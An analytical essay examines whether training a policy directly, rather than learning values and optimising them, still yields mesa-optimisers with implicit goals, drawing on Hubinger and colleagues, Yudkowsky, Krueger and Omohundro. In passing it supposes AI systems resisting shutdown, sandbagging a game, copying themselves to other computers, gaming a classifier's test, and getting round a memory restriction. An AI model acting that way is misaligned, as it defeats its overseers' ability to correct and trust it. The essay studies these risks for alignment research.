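# Whether competent learned policies inevitably become optimisers of implicit goals

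## Two ways to build a helpful AI, and the claim that they end in the same place

People who want an AI system to serve them can build it in two ways. They can have the system learn what they value, turn that into an explicit objective, and search for the actions that score highest on it. Or they can train the system directly to act in ways they would approve of, without ever writing down an objective. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how different these approaches are. Some hold that a system trained only to act well will pursue some objective anyway once it is capable enough, so both approaches produce the same kind of system.

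In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. It can be a short list of instructions or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. A reward is a number that scores a step of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out, collects rewards and adjusts its policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as "iterations of trials and evaluations". The aim is to find the policy with the greatest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) writes that total as R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …, where each s is a situation the system gets into and each a is what it does there. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people did or wrote, so it doesn't need rewards.

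A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that an agent's choices maximise the expected number. It resembles a reward, but a reward is something trainers give, while a utility function describes the agent's choices, whether or not anybody built it in. The utility function that describes a trained system can differ from the reward used to train it because, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the system's behaviour no longer depends on its trainers' objective once training is over. If it favours some outcome at that point, the reason lies in its own workings.

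Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour assumed to be optimal and infers a reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell begin by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, because behaviour alone does not identify a single one.

### What each approach asks people to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning is the natural tool for the first approach, value learning followed by optimisation. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. Engineers record people driving, infer how much weight the drivers put on various features of a journey, and then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on those weights, without needing to know the details of how the people drove. The article quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the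 most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This view has some merit, because a driver's reasons may still apply when the roads change, even if the driver's habits become useless.

The second approach, policy alignment, aims directly at the AI's actions. Abram Demski has proposed a version under that name. Another version is Paul Christiano's "approval-directed agents", which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. Engineers already build systems that look similar from the outside, for more practical reasons. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe robotics as a spectrum from structured pipelines, with separate parts for modelling the world and planning, to single networks that learn to turn sensor readings directly into movements.

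Reinforcement learning can appear in either approach, which causes some confusion. The approaches differ in what people teach the system. In value learning, people teach it which outcomes are good and leave it to work out the actions. Policy alignment involves teaching it which actions are good, sometimes using a score for approval.

The second approach can seem safer because the first may apply a powerful search to a slightly wrong objective, and such a search tends to find actions that score well because of the error. Suppose a delivery firm studies its couriers and concludes that they value parcels being scanned at the destination, which is nearly right. A weak search on this objective produces brisk deliveries, but a powerful one may discover that scanning one parcel four thousand times scores higher than a day of real deliveries. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah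 calls the general worry the misspecified goal argument, in which a very intelligent system makes long-term plans for its goal, and those plans work against the people who set it if the goal is even slightly wrong.

Imitation was attractive because a policy that copies good couriers has no such score to maximise. It will make mistakes, perhaps many, but nothing in it selects for the ones that would raise a score.

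The appeal of training a policy directly, though, depends on what the policy is like inside. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano reports a common objection to this approach, which is that the simplest way to represent a policy is often as a goal together with a model of the world. The people who raised this meant that it would be more efficient to just learn the goal. More worryingly, if a goal and a world model are the shortest way to write down a good policy, then training that searches for a good policy may well produce both, along with a planner to connect them.

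### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the claim that the two approaches converge goes like this.

1. A policy that performs well across many varied situations has to contain a learned optimiser (also called a mesa-optimiser): a search inside the trained model, over possible actions or plans, with an internal criterion that training produced and nobody wrote. (This premise is about mechanism.)
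2. Alternatively, a competent policy avoids patterns of choice that leave it worse off by its own lights, and any policy that avoids them acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. (Behaviour.)
3. Either of these gives the policy an implicit goal, meaning an outcome that it favours although no designer specified it. (This step leads from mechanism, or from a description of behaviour, to a prediction about behaviour.)
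4. A capable system with an implicit goal that is slightly wrong fails in the same way as a capable system with a written objective that is slightly wrong. (Safety.)
5. So training the policy directly buys no safety. (Safety; the conclusion.)

Premises 1 and 2 are each independently enough to establish premise 3. Someone who thinks neural networks never search can therefore still accept the argument through premise 2, and someone who thinks the mathematics of rational choice is irrelevant to neural networks can accept it through premise 1. The argument needs both premise 3 and premise 4.

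*Institutional AI* (2026) gives one of the firmest statements of premise 1. It claims that training on diverse tasks favours compact algorithms that carry out their own search, because storing the right response to every situation would take exponentially more parameters. The corresponding claim for premise 2 is that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources, which *There are no coherence theorems* quotes in order to reject. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* briefly defends premise 4, arguing that systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at achieving them, so any mismatch between their goals and ours is a serious risk.

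Such a mismatch can arise without anyone making an obvious error. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes, where every door in training happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door. One could argue that this is worse than a badly written objective, since people can at least read what they wrote.

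### A courier in four rooms

The word "optimiser" (or "maximiser") means different things at different points in that argument, and a toy example helps to separate them. Four rooms form a ring, with doors from A to B, B to D, D to C, and C back to A. A robot courier starts in A and has to bring a parcel to D.

One design stores a table with two lines: in A, go to B; in B, go to D. The other has a map of the rooms and the goal "reach D". At every step it searches the map for the shortest open route and makes the first move on it. Two routes from A are equally short, so suppose it breaks the tie in favour of B. While every door is open, the two couriers make identical moves, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

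If the door between B and D shuts while the courier is in B, the table courier looks up B, gets "go to D", and pushes at the door. Because it is still in B, it repeats this forever. The planner crosses the door off its map, searches again, finds the route B, A, C, D, and delivers the parcel in three moves. If both couriers are placed in C, the planner needs only one move to finish, while the table has no entry for C.

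Shah makes the same point with noughts and crosses. One program works out its move by looking ahead through the possible replies, and another looks its move up in an enormous table. They play the same game until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives students a related warning that a neural network can memorise its training data, answer perfectly on all of it, and still be no good on anything new.

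So is the table courier an optimiser? That depends on which of three things one means.

Calling a policy an optimiser might mean only that its behaviour can be described as maximising something. Both couriers are always optimisers in that sense. Even the table courier's endless pushing at the shut door perfectly fits a utility function that awards a point for every push. Hubinger and colleagues remark that bricks and bottle caps have objectives of this kind too, since a bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. They add that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

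One might instead mean that "it is trying to reach D" predicts the courier's behaviour better than rival descriptions do. This is close to Shah's suggestion that a system is goal-directed when one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve the goal. The description predicts what the planner will do whichever door is shut, but it predicts what the table courier will do only until the first door is shut, after which "it follows two lines of instructions" is the better predictor.

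Or one might mean that the courier runs a search inside. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The planner does this, unlike the table courier, but one has to look inside a system to find out whether it does.

The last two meanings are different, although the planner satisfies both, because a third courier can satisfy one without the other. This courier has sensors that report which doors are shut, and a much bigger table. Each of the four doors can be open or shut, which makes 16 combinations, and there are three rooms other than D, so the table needs 48 lines. Someone works out the best move for each line in advance (in 23 of the 48 there is no way through and the best move is to wait). This courier goes round the shut door exactly as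 the planner does, and we can predict its moves just as well by assuming it is trying to reach D. But it never searches, because someone did all the searching when they filled in the table.

Adding a door directly from A to D takes one more line on the planner's map, but the table courier will ignore the door until someone rewrites its table. The table also grows quickly. With 20 doors, it needs more than a million lines for each room. These limits are the intuition behind premise 1 and the reason *Institutional AI* gives for expecting search. They are a good reason to doubt that a capable network is a giant table, but a weaker reason to conclude that it searches, because many designs fall between the two. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* describes a spectrum from systems that compute the best answer on the spot to systems that evaluate a function they learned beforehand,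 and places people somewhere in the middle.

A system can also search without steering the world. Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* gives the example of a program that solves linear programs, a standard type of mathematical optimisation problem. If its output were connected to a robot's controls in some arbitrary way, there would be no reason to expect the robot to push its surroundings in any particular direction. Skalse's opposite example is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps its estimates in a table. It comes to push its environment in a consistent direction without running an internal optimisation algorithm.

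Once these meanings are separated, premise 3 seems to need the most support. Premise 1, if true, establishes only that the system searches, and it might be searching over almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search brings enough structure for coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Premise 2 provides only a description of the system, and if that description can be as loose as the one that fits a bottle cap, it also fits the two-line courier. Premise 4 requires a system whose behaviour in new circumstances can be predicted from a goal, because the danger comes from systems that get round obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. As Shah notes, the worry that an AI system will resist being switched off is a prediction of this kind, about a situation the system may never have met.

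### How much weight "inevitably" carries

The strongest version of the claim is that no policy can be competent without becoming an optimiser of an implicit goal, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. A weaker version is that training usually produces such optimisers. The weakest is that some kinds of training do and others do not.

Writers on the subject switch between these too freely. *Institutional AI* calls the emergence of internal optimisers a structural problem, which sounds like the full-strength claim, but the mechanism it describes is a training bias towards compact algorithms, which other pressures can outweigh. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues made the much weaker claim that some systems might contain learned optimisers and others would not, and they called the conditions that produce them "very poorly understood".

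"Competent" is also ambiguous. The two-line courier is competent in a building where the doors stay open. If competence instead means reaching the outcome whatever gets in the way, then every competent policy is goal-directed by definition, and the only open question is how it reaches the outcome. The claim is empirical only if competence is measured separately from goal-directedness, for example by performance on a wide range of tasks that people care about.

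Even the "usually" version of the claim would be a problem for safety. A developer who trains a policy directly in order to avoid a dangerous objective would get little reassurance from knowing that exceptions are possible in principle. But if the claim holds only for some kinds of training, the developer's choice of training method can decide whether the policy ends up with an implicit goal.

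## The case that competence requires a learned optimiser

Premise 1 is that a competent policy has to contain a learned optimiser. Its supporters start from the idea that acting well means picking good options out of many bad ones. Either training does the picking in advance and leaves the policy with good habits, or the policy does it afresh each time it acts. They argue that as situations become more varied, training has to supply more habits, until it is easier to build a policy that does its own picking.

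Hubinger and colleagues worked this idea out in the most detail. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser because it searches through possible policies for one that scores well. For a neural network, this algorithm is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to improve the score. If training produces a policy that itself searches through possible actions, that policy is a second optimiser, and programmers chose only the base optimiser's criterion.

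Proponents cite evolution as a precedent. It selected organisms for leaving descendants, and in most of them, such as plants, it produced fixed responses. In humans it also produced brains that plan, often for ends other than spreading our genes (people decide not to have children, for instance). Hubinger and colleagues regard this as something of an existence proof, but warn that the analogy doesn't hold up under intense scrutiny. Human evolution shows that a selection process without foresight can produce planners. It is much weaker evidence that such a process must produce them, because plants have done very well without planning.

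### Splitting a training budget

Hubinger and colleagues make the argument more precise with a toy model that measures selection in bits. One bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesise that guaranteeing any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the policy itself.

Suppose that an environment comes in N versions and that each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure, which then contributes x bits of its own in whichever version the policy meets. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning habits, and training has to share these among all the versions. The total for each version is

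(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest, without overspending (f(x) can't exceed P). Only the tuning term shrinks as N grows. A habit tuned for one version is useless in the others, but a search procedure works in all of them.

The paper doesn't specify f, so these numbers are invented. If P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build, then using all of P produces ten bits of search.

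| Versions (N) | Bits per version if all goes into tuning | Bits per version if all goes into search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Search takes fewer bits than tuning once there are more than 100 versions. Adding one bit of tuning to each of N versions takes N bits, while adding one bit of search takes 100 bits regardless of N.

The switch is this abrupt only because each extra bit of search takes the same number of bits from training. If each extra bit takes more than the last, as with f(x) = 10x², training divides its bits between search and tuning. With 20 versions, it uses 10 bits to produce one bit of search. With 100 versions, it uses 250 bits to produce five bits of search, and each version gets another 7.5 bits from tuning. From 200 versions upwards, all the bits go into search.

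Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. I think the most important is that the versions have nothing in common.

Suppose 1,000 mazes fall into 20 families, and one set of habits works for every maze in a family. Tuning then supplies 50 bits per maze instead of one, and easily beats search. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that N is vague for similar reasons. So the model shows what follows if habits don't carry over between situations, but not how often they carry over.

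It also assumes that the difficulty of learning to search doesn't depend on N, because a search algorithm is much the same in every task. That is reasonable for mazes, but less so for tasks where predicting the results of an action is itself hard to learn, since the quality of a search is limited by the accuracy of its predictions.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search (looking ahead through moves and replies). The best chess, Go and shogi programs at the time combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written by hand, and the network would have no such help. They considered these games exceptions. In most cases they thought training favoured heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a typical model than to run it. Noughts and crosses,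 for example, needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Researchers have since looked for learned search inside some game-playing networks and found signs of it.

### Why a short policy might be one that searches

A separate argument is that base optimisers generally favour simpler policies, and a very short search procedure can encode a very complicated policy.

A courier works in a building with 100 rooms and may have to go from any room to any other. A table giving the first move for every start and destination has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. If no room has more than four doors, and each door joins two rooms, a map lists at most 200 doors, and one search routine can use it to plan every journey. With 1,000 rooms, the table has a million entries and the map at most 2,000 doors, while the routine stays the same length.

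In a small building, the table is shorter because the routine takes up space in addition to the map. If the routine takes as much space as 500 table entries, the map and routine together become shorter than the table at 24 rooms.

Hubinger and colleagues give a more surprising example, in which training uses only one very long maze. Listing every turn takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training may produce a policy that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

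This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it explains how a search could appear without anyone rewarding it. But it depends on the alternatives. If the 100 rooms form a ten-by-ten grid with every door open, the rule "walk to the right column, then to the right row" is shorter than either the table or the map, and it involves no search. Compression favours the shortest policy that exploits the structure of the task, which will be search when the layout is irregular and the goal keeps changing, but often something else when the layout is regular.

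### What in the training process helps or hinders

Even if a searching policy would score best, training still has to find it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, most of which have to improve the score, and half a search procedure may not improve it at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. In the toy model, it would mean that if the first useful bit of search requires more than the whole budget, no amount of variety will produce it.

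A bigger network can represent more algorithms, including ones that search, so it may be more likely to contain a learned optimiser. But a limit on size favours compact policies, such as search, because training has to get as much performance as it can from a small network. Growth may therefore make search easier to represent but less necessary.

Searching a map takes many steps, whereas looking up an answer in a table takes one. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned optimisers by pushing the work of optimisation back into training, although they expect a penalty on description length to favour them. They mention a conjecture that neither the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest successive layers can be a learned optimiser. The intuition is that a circuit can't loop, so it has to lay out every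 repetition of a search in separate gates. A search that is short as a program may therefore be large as a circuit.

A single pass through a neural network is like a circuit in this respect, which is one reason to expect less search than the courier's map suggests. Memory favours search, because a network that can store intermediate results and come back to them has more time to finish a long computation. Many current language models have this kind of memory, since they write out their reasoning before they answer and read it back as they go.

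Evolution was also under a pressure towards compression that gradient descent lacks, because it selected DNA, which then had to build a brain, whereas gradient descent sets each of a network's numbers directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, gives a rough estimate of this bottleneck in a discussion with the essayist Scott Alexander about how people acquire morals. He estimates that 7.5 megabytes of the genome contain the instructions for wiring a brain with 100 trillion connections. Almost nothing that such a brain needs to know will fit in that space, so selection strongly favoured brains that work things out for themselves. A trained network has much more room for ready-made answers. This difference weakens evolution as a precedent, but it doesn't affect the argument from varied situations.

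Developers can also reduce the pressure deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many separate systems on narrow tasks instead of one general system, which keeps N small for each. They also suggest writing the search by hand and having the network learn only the objective, which reduces the pressure on the network to develop its own search. This second remedy is odd in the context of the original question, because it is very nearly the first of the two approaches that policy alignment was meant to replace.

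### Predicting people who have goals

Even imitation learning, which looks like the best way to avoid learned optimisers, may produce them, because people plan and a model that predicts them may have to plan as well. Hubinger and colleagues list modelling humans among the task features that favour learned optimisers. Predicting somebody's behaviour might require something close to human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. They add that this could apply even when the model's task isn't to predict people, because people produced so much of the training data.

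The computer engineer Wei Dai made the argument more directly in reply to Shah, who had offered an imitator as an example of an agent without goals. Suppose the person being imitated is pursuing a goal. To predict what she will do in a situation the training data doesn't cover, the imitator seemingly has to do the same sort of computation as she does. If it can't, it doesn't generalise, and Dai would call it more of a tool than an agent.

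If a model is trained on one human courier's journeys, and a flood then closes a bridge that was open on every day in the records, no past journey shows which route she will take. She will think about which streets are still open and take the quickest of them, so an accurate prediction has to come from the same considerations. Because the model acts on its predictions, it will also go round the flood, and its behaviour there will be as goal-directed as hers.

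Shah agreed that an imitator of people would be roughly as goal-directed as people are, but he thought it mattered where the goal comes from. If a person changes goals and an assistant that is still learning from her switches too, then it was following her all along rather than aiming at the first goal. In unfamiliar cases, it might stop and look for more evidence about what she would do. When another participant asked about a model whose training had finished, Shah agreed that it would probably keep pursuing the old goal, unless it had also learned how she decides to change her mind.

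That exchange seems to me to leave Dai's argument standing for finished models, with a limit on what it shows.

The imitator would search the way the courier does, for the same ends and about as well. A more capable imitator should copy her more exactly, whereas a more capable courier would be better at getting what she wants. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter rebut a stronger argument, that a goal-directed part of an imitator would try to gain control over people.

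### When Yudkowsky expects consequentialist reasoning

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of hard problems. Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with a goal. In a discussion with Alexander, Yudkowsky tests for it by asking whether a system reaches the same kind of outcome from many different starting points. A blender is good at blending apples without having that as a goal. If a blender pushed itself off the counter, got into the fruit drawer and blended the apples, and did so in several different houses, he would begin to suspect that it was a consequentialist.

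By this standard, he thought GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was "very probably" not a consequentialist, although the training process that produced it was something like one. He considered systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because they rely so heavily on tree search. But AlphaGo's consequentialism is limited to the Go board. A more consequentialist Go system might lose on purpose to encourage people to play it more often, or copy itself onto other computers to win more games.

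AlphaGo isn't an example of training producing a search, because programmers wrote its tree search. The blender test concerns only behaviour, so it can't settle premise 1 on its own. The courier with the 48-line table would pass it without searching. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that nobody can fill in such a table for the whole world.

In a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky explained more clearly why he expects capable systems to perform search. Ngo suggested that developers might build systems that understand the world better than people do but are much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems have a common form, in which one looks for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. He said he would be very surprised to learn that the problems he thinks of in this way are really something else. On this view, a system that gets good at such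 problems has become good at search, whatever subject it learned on.

Yudkowsky compared skills in different domains to driving cars of different colours. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common. Ngo's counterexample was a system that becomes superhuman at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought the example sounded plausible only to someone who didn't know what proving theorems has in common with making tools or manipulating people.

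The comparison concerns what a system is able to do, so it doesn't establish what the system will do. Yudkowsky allows that one could build a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. A theorem prover might likewise have a general ability to plan but use it only on theorems. Jeremy Gillen argues from novel obstacles that a system would use such an ability more widely, but that is a separate argument.

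Language models already didn't fit neatly with either man's view. Ngo pointed out that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agent-like. Yudkowsky saw it as a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models larger wouldn't by itself produce general intelligence. Developers have since trained much more capable models, but they have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning on task outcomes, so the newer models' success doesn't show which man was right.

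### Krueger's convergent rationality thesis

The arguments so far are that certain tasks call for search. In 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger gave the name "convergent rationality thesis" to the broader claim that AI systems tend to become more rational, in the sense of more consequentialist or agent-like, as they become more capable. He said the claim was still too loosely formulated to deserve the word "thesis".

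Krueger's main example is a classifier, a model that sorts data into categories. Some of the data is ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. A classifier could still get a perfect score by changing the test so that every item belonged to the same category. A consequentialist that wanted a high score would do this if it could. In his experience, ordinary classifiers don't, even when they have the opportunity. If a strong version of the thesis is true, they will start to when they have enough capacity and are under enough pressure to score well.

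Krueger suspected that this strong version is wrong. He compared a system improving itself to someone counting up by ones, who reaches ever larger numbers but never infinity. A system might likewise make itself more rational without ever crossing certain boundaries, unless it started beyond them. He thought the main argument against the thesis was that rationality looks like a design choice. Engineers can build a system that considers only its immediate decision, or one whose model of the world contains deliberate errors.

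Krueger also saw reasons to doubt that such restrictions will hold. Random changes combined with selection might carry a system over a boundary that it would never cross by improving itself. A system can also make up for a missing ability by using its surroundings. OpenAI trained simulated robots with a policy that had no memory, and its researchers believed that the robots sometimes stored information in the position of their arms. Nobody had intended this, and the robots needn't have planned to get round the restriction. Krueger thought the argument about learned optimisers was broadly correct, and it was the best argument for convergence he knew of.

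Shah wrote in a draft newsletter summary of the thesis that systems "must" become more agent-like as they become more capable. Krueger replied that this was too strong. He preferred to say that increasing a system's capabilities without limit makes it more agent-like without limit. His version describes the direction of a trend, so it allows for a very capable system that isn't much of an agent yet.

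They also disagreed about what was driving the trend. Shah thought goal-directed systems were likely, mainly because people have goals and will build systems to achieve them. On this view, training produces learned optimisers because of the tasks people set. Krueger wanted the thesis to cover convergence that nobody aims for. Shah wasn't sure the thesis would then have any content, since it is hard to define "capable" without mentioning tasks people care about. Krueger's version is more troubling for someone hoping to train a safe policy directly, because careful choices by developers would not be enough to avoid the convergence.

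### What would turn the tendency into a necessity

If these arguments are sound, training tends to produce learned optimisers when it covers many situations that call for different responses, when habits from one situation are of little use in the next, and when it favours short policies more than fast ones. The network also needs enough capacity and time to search, and gradient descent has to be able to reach such an optimiser in small steps.

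None of this makes search necessary, because in the toy model more tuning can always replace it. If there are 1,000 versions, and search always takes 100 bits of training for each bit it provides per version, then search can provide ten bits per version with 1,000 bits of training. Tuning alone needs 10,000 bits to do the same. A developer who wanted to avoid search could match that performance with ten times as much training.

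But as variety increases, tuning requires more resources relative to search. With a million versions, it requires 10,000 times as much, which no developer could sustain for long. The best argument that competence requires a learned optimiser is therefore that the real world is effectively endless in its variety, so a policy competent in most of it can't have learned its responses in advance. This argument assumes, as the toy model does, that what a policy learns in one situation doesn't help in others. In neural networks it often does help, which is largely why they are useful.

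Yudkowsky also does not claim that competence requires a learned optimiser in principle. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little. Under that model, for example, a system with shallow patterns, a very wide memory and a great deal of search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He said that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He is pessimistic about what people will find with current methods in the time they have.

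A tendency may still be enough to worry a developer. One reply to Krueger was that a 1% chance that the thesis is true has most of the practical implications of its being true, so anyone whose safety plan depends on its being false needs strong evidence against it. Krueger largely agreed but objected to insisting on high-confidence plans. He would rather reduce the risk as fast as possible, which can mean working to make unsafe-looking methods safer.

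## The case that pressure towards consistent choice makes policies into maximisers

A policy can act like a maximiser without searching, as the courier with the 48-line table does, and premise 2 builds on this possibility. Supporters of the premise call an agent's choices "coherent" if they contain no patterns that leave the agent worse off by its own standards. They argue that anything that removes such patterns pushes a policy towards maximising.

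### What a cycle of preferences costs

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. The agent then has A again and the same preferences, but $3 less, so the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. An agent that started with $100 would have $1 left after 33 rounds. The agent counted every swap as an improvement, so we can see that something has gone wrong without deciding what it ought to want.

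Reasonable rules of thumb can produce such a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of rational choice, describes an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The academic would give up $500 in salary for a higher rank, but prefers the money when the difference is $1,000. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer. A learned policy made of many separate habits could contain a similar cycle, because each habit can look reasonable by itself.

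An obvious reply is that an agent that knows three offers are coming can reason backwards. Once it has B, it will pay to get A back, so taking B means ending up with A minus a fee. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C and the pump fails.

But in another sequence of offers, looking ahead leads the agent to pay. The agent again starts with A, and the trader first offers to stop trading if it pays 1 to keep A. If it refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses B, he offers C. The agent knows it would accept C at the end, because it prefers C to A. When the trader offers B, the agent is therefore choosing between B and C, so it would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus 1, and the agent pays as long as it prefers A to B by more than the fee. It knew the whole sequence in advance and still paid for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every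 offer. This is how *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a successful pump. A longer sequence of the same kind can cost the agent more than $1,000,000 if small gifts of money don't change its preferences.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A cycle is only one kind of inconsistency. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about which preferences amount to maximising a utility function. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They required four things, known as axioms:

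1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
4. Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting N instead.

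If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ. Conversely, anything that chooses by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late or lose it, and prefers these outcomes in that order. We can set the utility of "on time" to 1 and of "lost" to 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to the courier as a certain late delivery. If that gamble has a 70% chance of "on time", then "late" has a utility of 0.7. A route with an 80% chance of being on time and a 20% chance of losing the parcel has an expected utility of 0.8. A route that is equally likely to be on time or late has an expected utility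 of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the courier must prefer the second route.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, the two routes score 100 and 105, and the courier's choice stays the same.

The courier doesn't have to store these numbers or calculate with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that we can either treat utilities as basic and use them to determine what to prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive utilities from them. Premise 2 needs only derived utilities, so it could apply to a policy that is just a table.

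Money pumps give agents a reason to satisfy the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends pumps that exploit agents violating completeness, transitivity or independence. For example, suppose an agent violates independence because it prefers A to B but, when it holds a ticket that gives A on heads and C on tails, would pay 1 to have the ticket give B on heads instead. It pays before the coin is tossed. On heads it gets B, then pays another 1 to swap B for A. On tails it gets C. Either way it ends up with what the original ticket would have given it, but it has lost 2 on heads or 1 on tails.

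For continuity, the book contains only something close to a money pump. An agent might pay a penny to remove any risk of losing a parcel, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. That seems odd, but the agent does get something in return.

### From the theorem to a prediction about trained policies

The theorem describes agents that already satisfy the axioms. *Why you must maximize expected utility* makes the bolder claim that anyone with "a consistent direction in which you are trying to steer the future" has to be an expected utility maximiser. To predict anything about trained policies, supporters need an argument that training or something else will produce that consistency.

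1. An inconsistent policy sometimes gives up things it values and gets nothing for them.
2. Training, competition or the system's own self-correction tends to remove such losses.
3. Removing them brings the policy's choices closer to satisfying the axioms.
4. So as policies become more capable, they act more like maximisers of some utility function.

Training is the simplest case. If a purchasing policy earns reward for profit, a version that goes round the cycle earns 3 less per round than one that refuses to trade. Reinforcement learning will favour the refusal, and the policy can acquire it as a habit, without any reasoning about why the cycle loses money. Competition has a similar effect among firms, since a firm whose policy loses money has less to spend on growth.

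The argument doesn't require perfect consistency. Katja Grace, reconstructing it for AI Impacts, includes only the prediction that advanced AI will become more coherent until further improvement isn't worth the effort. She adds that the AI will probably be coherent enough by then that people can't anticipate its remaining inconsistencies. That would be enough for premise 2, because people who can't find a system's inconsistencies can't use them to predict or control it.

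However, training removes only losses that lower the trainers' score in situations that came up during training. A policy can indefinitely keep a cycle of preferences among options that training never offered.

### Omohundro's self-improving machine

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. People in a market have an incentive to find such flaws and profit from them, and competing species do the same in evolution. But these pressures act only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. A machine that can examine and rewrite itself can also look for vulnerabilities nobody has found yet. Omohundro expected it to have an incentive to remove every vulnerability, if that doesn't take too many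 resources, and to become more like a rational economic agent as it does so.

He also described how an implicit goal could become explicit. Designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in its algorithm. If the system can predict the effects of its actions, it will predict that its future versions will also modify themselves. To make sure those changes serve its present goals, it has to make those goals explicit and settle conflicts between them. For example, a machine that plays both chess and draughts needs some way to decide how much a game of one is worth in games of the other, and a utility function provides it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

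If Omohundro is right, a developer who trains a policy directly may still end up with a system that has a written objective, because the system will write one itself. This claim goes well beyond the theorem, which only implies that a coherent agent acts as if it had a utility function. It also depends on the definition that opens his talk, in which an intelligent system is one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He therefore explains how a system with rough or conflicting goals might make them precise and consistent, but not why a trained policy would have goals at all.

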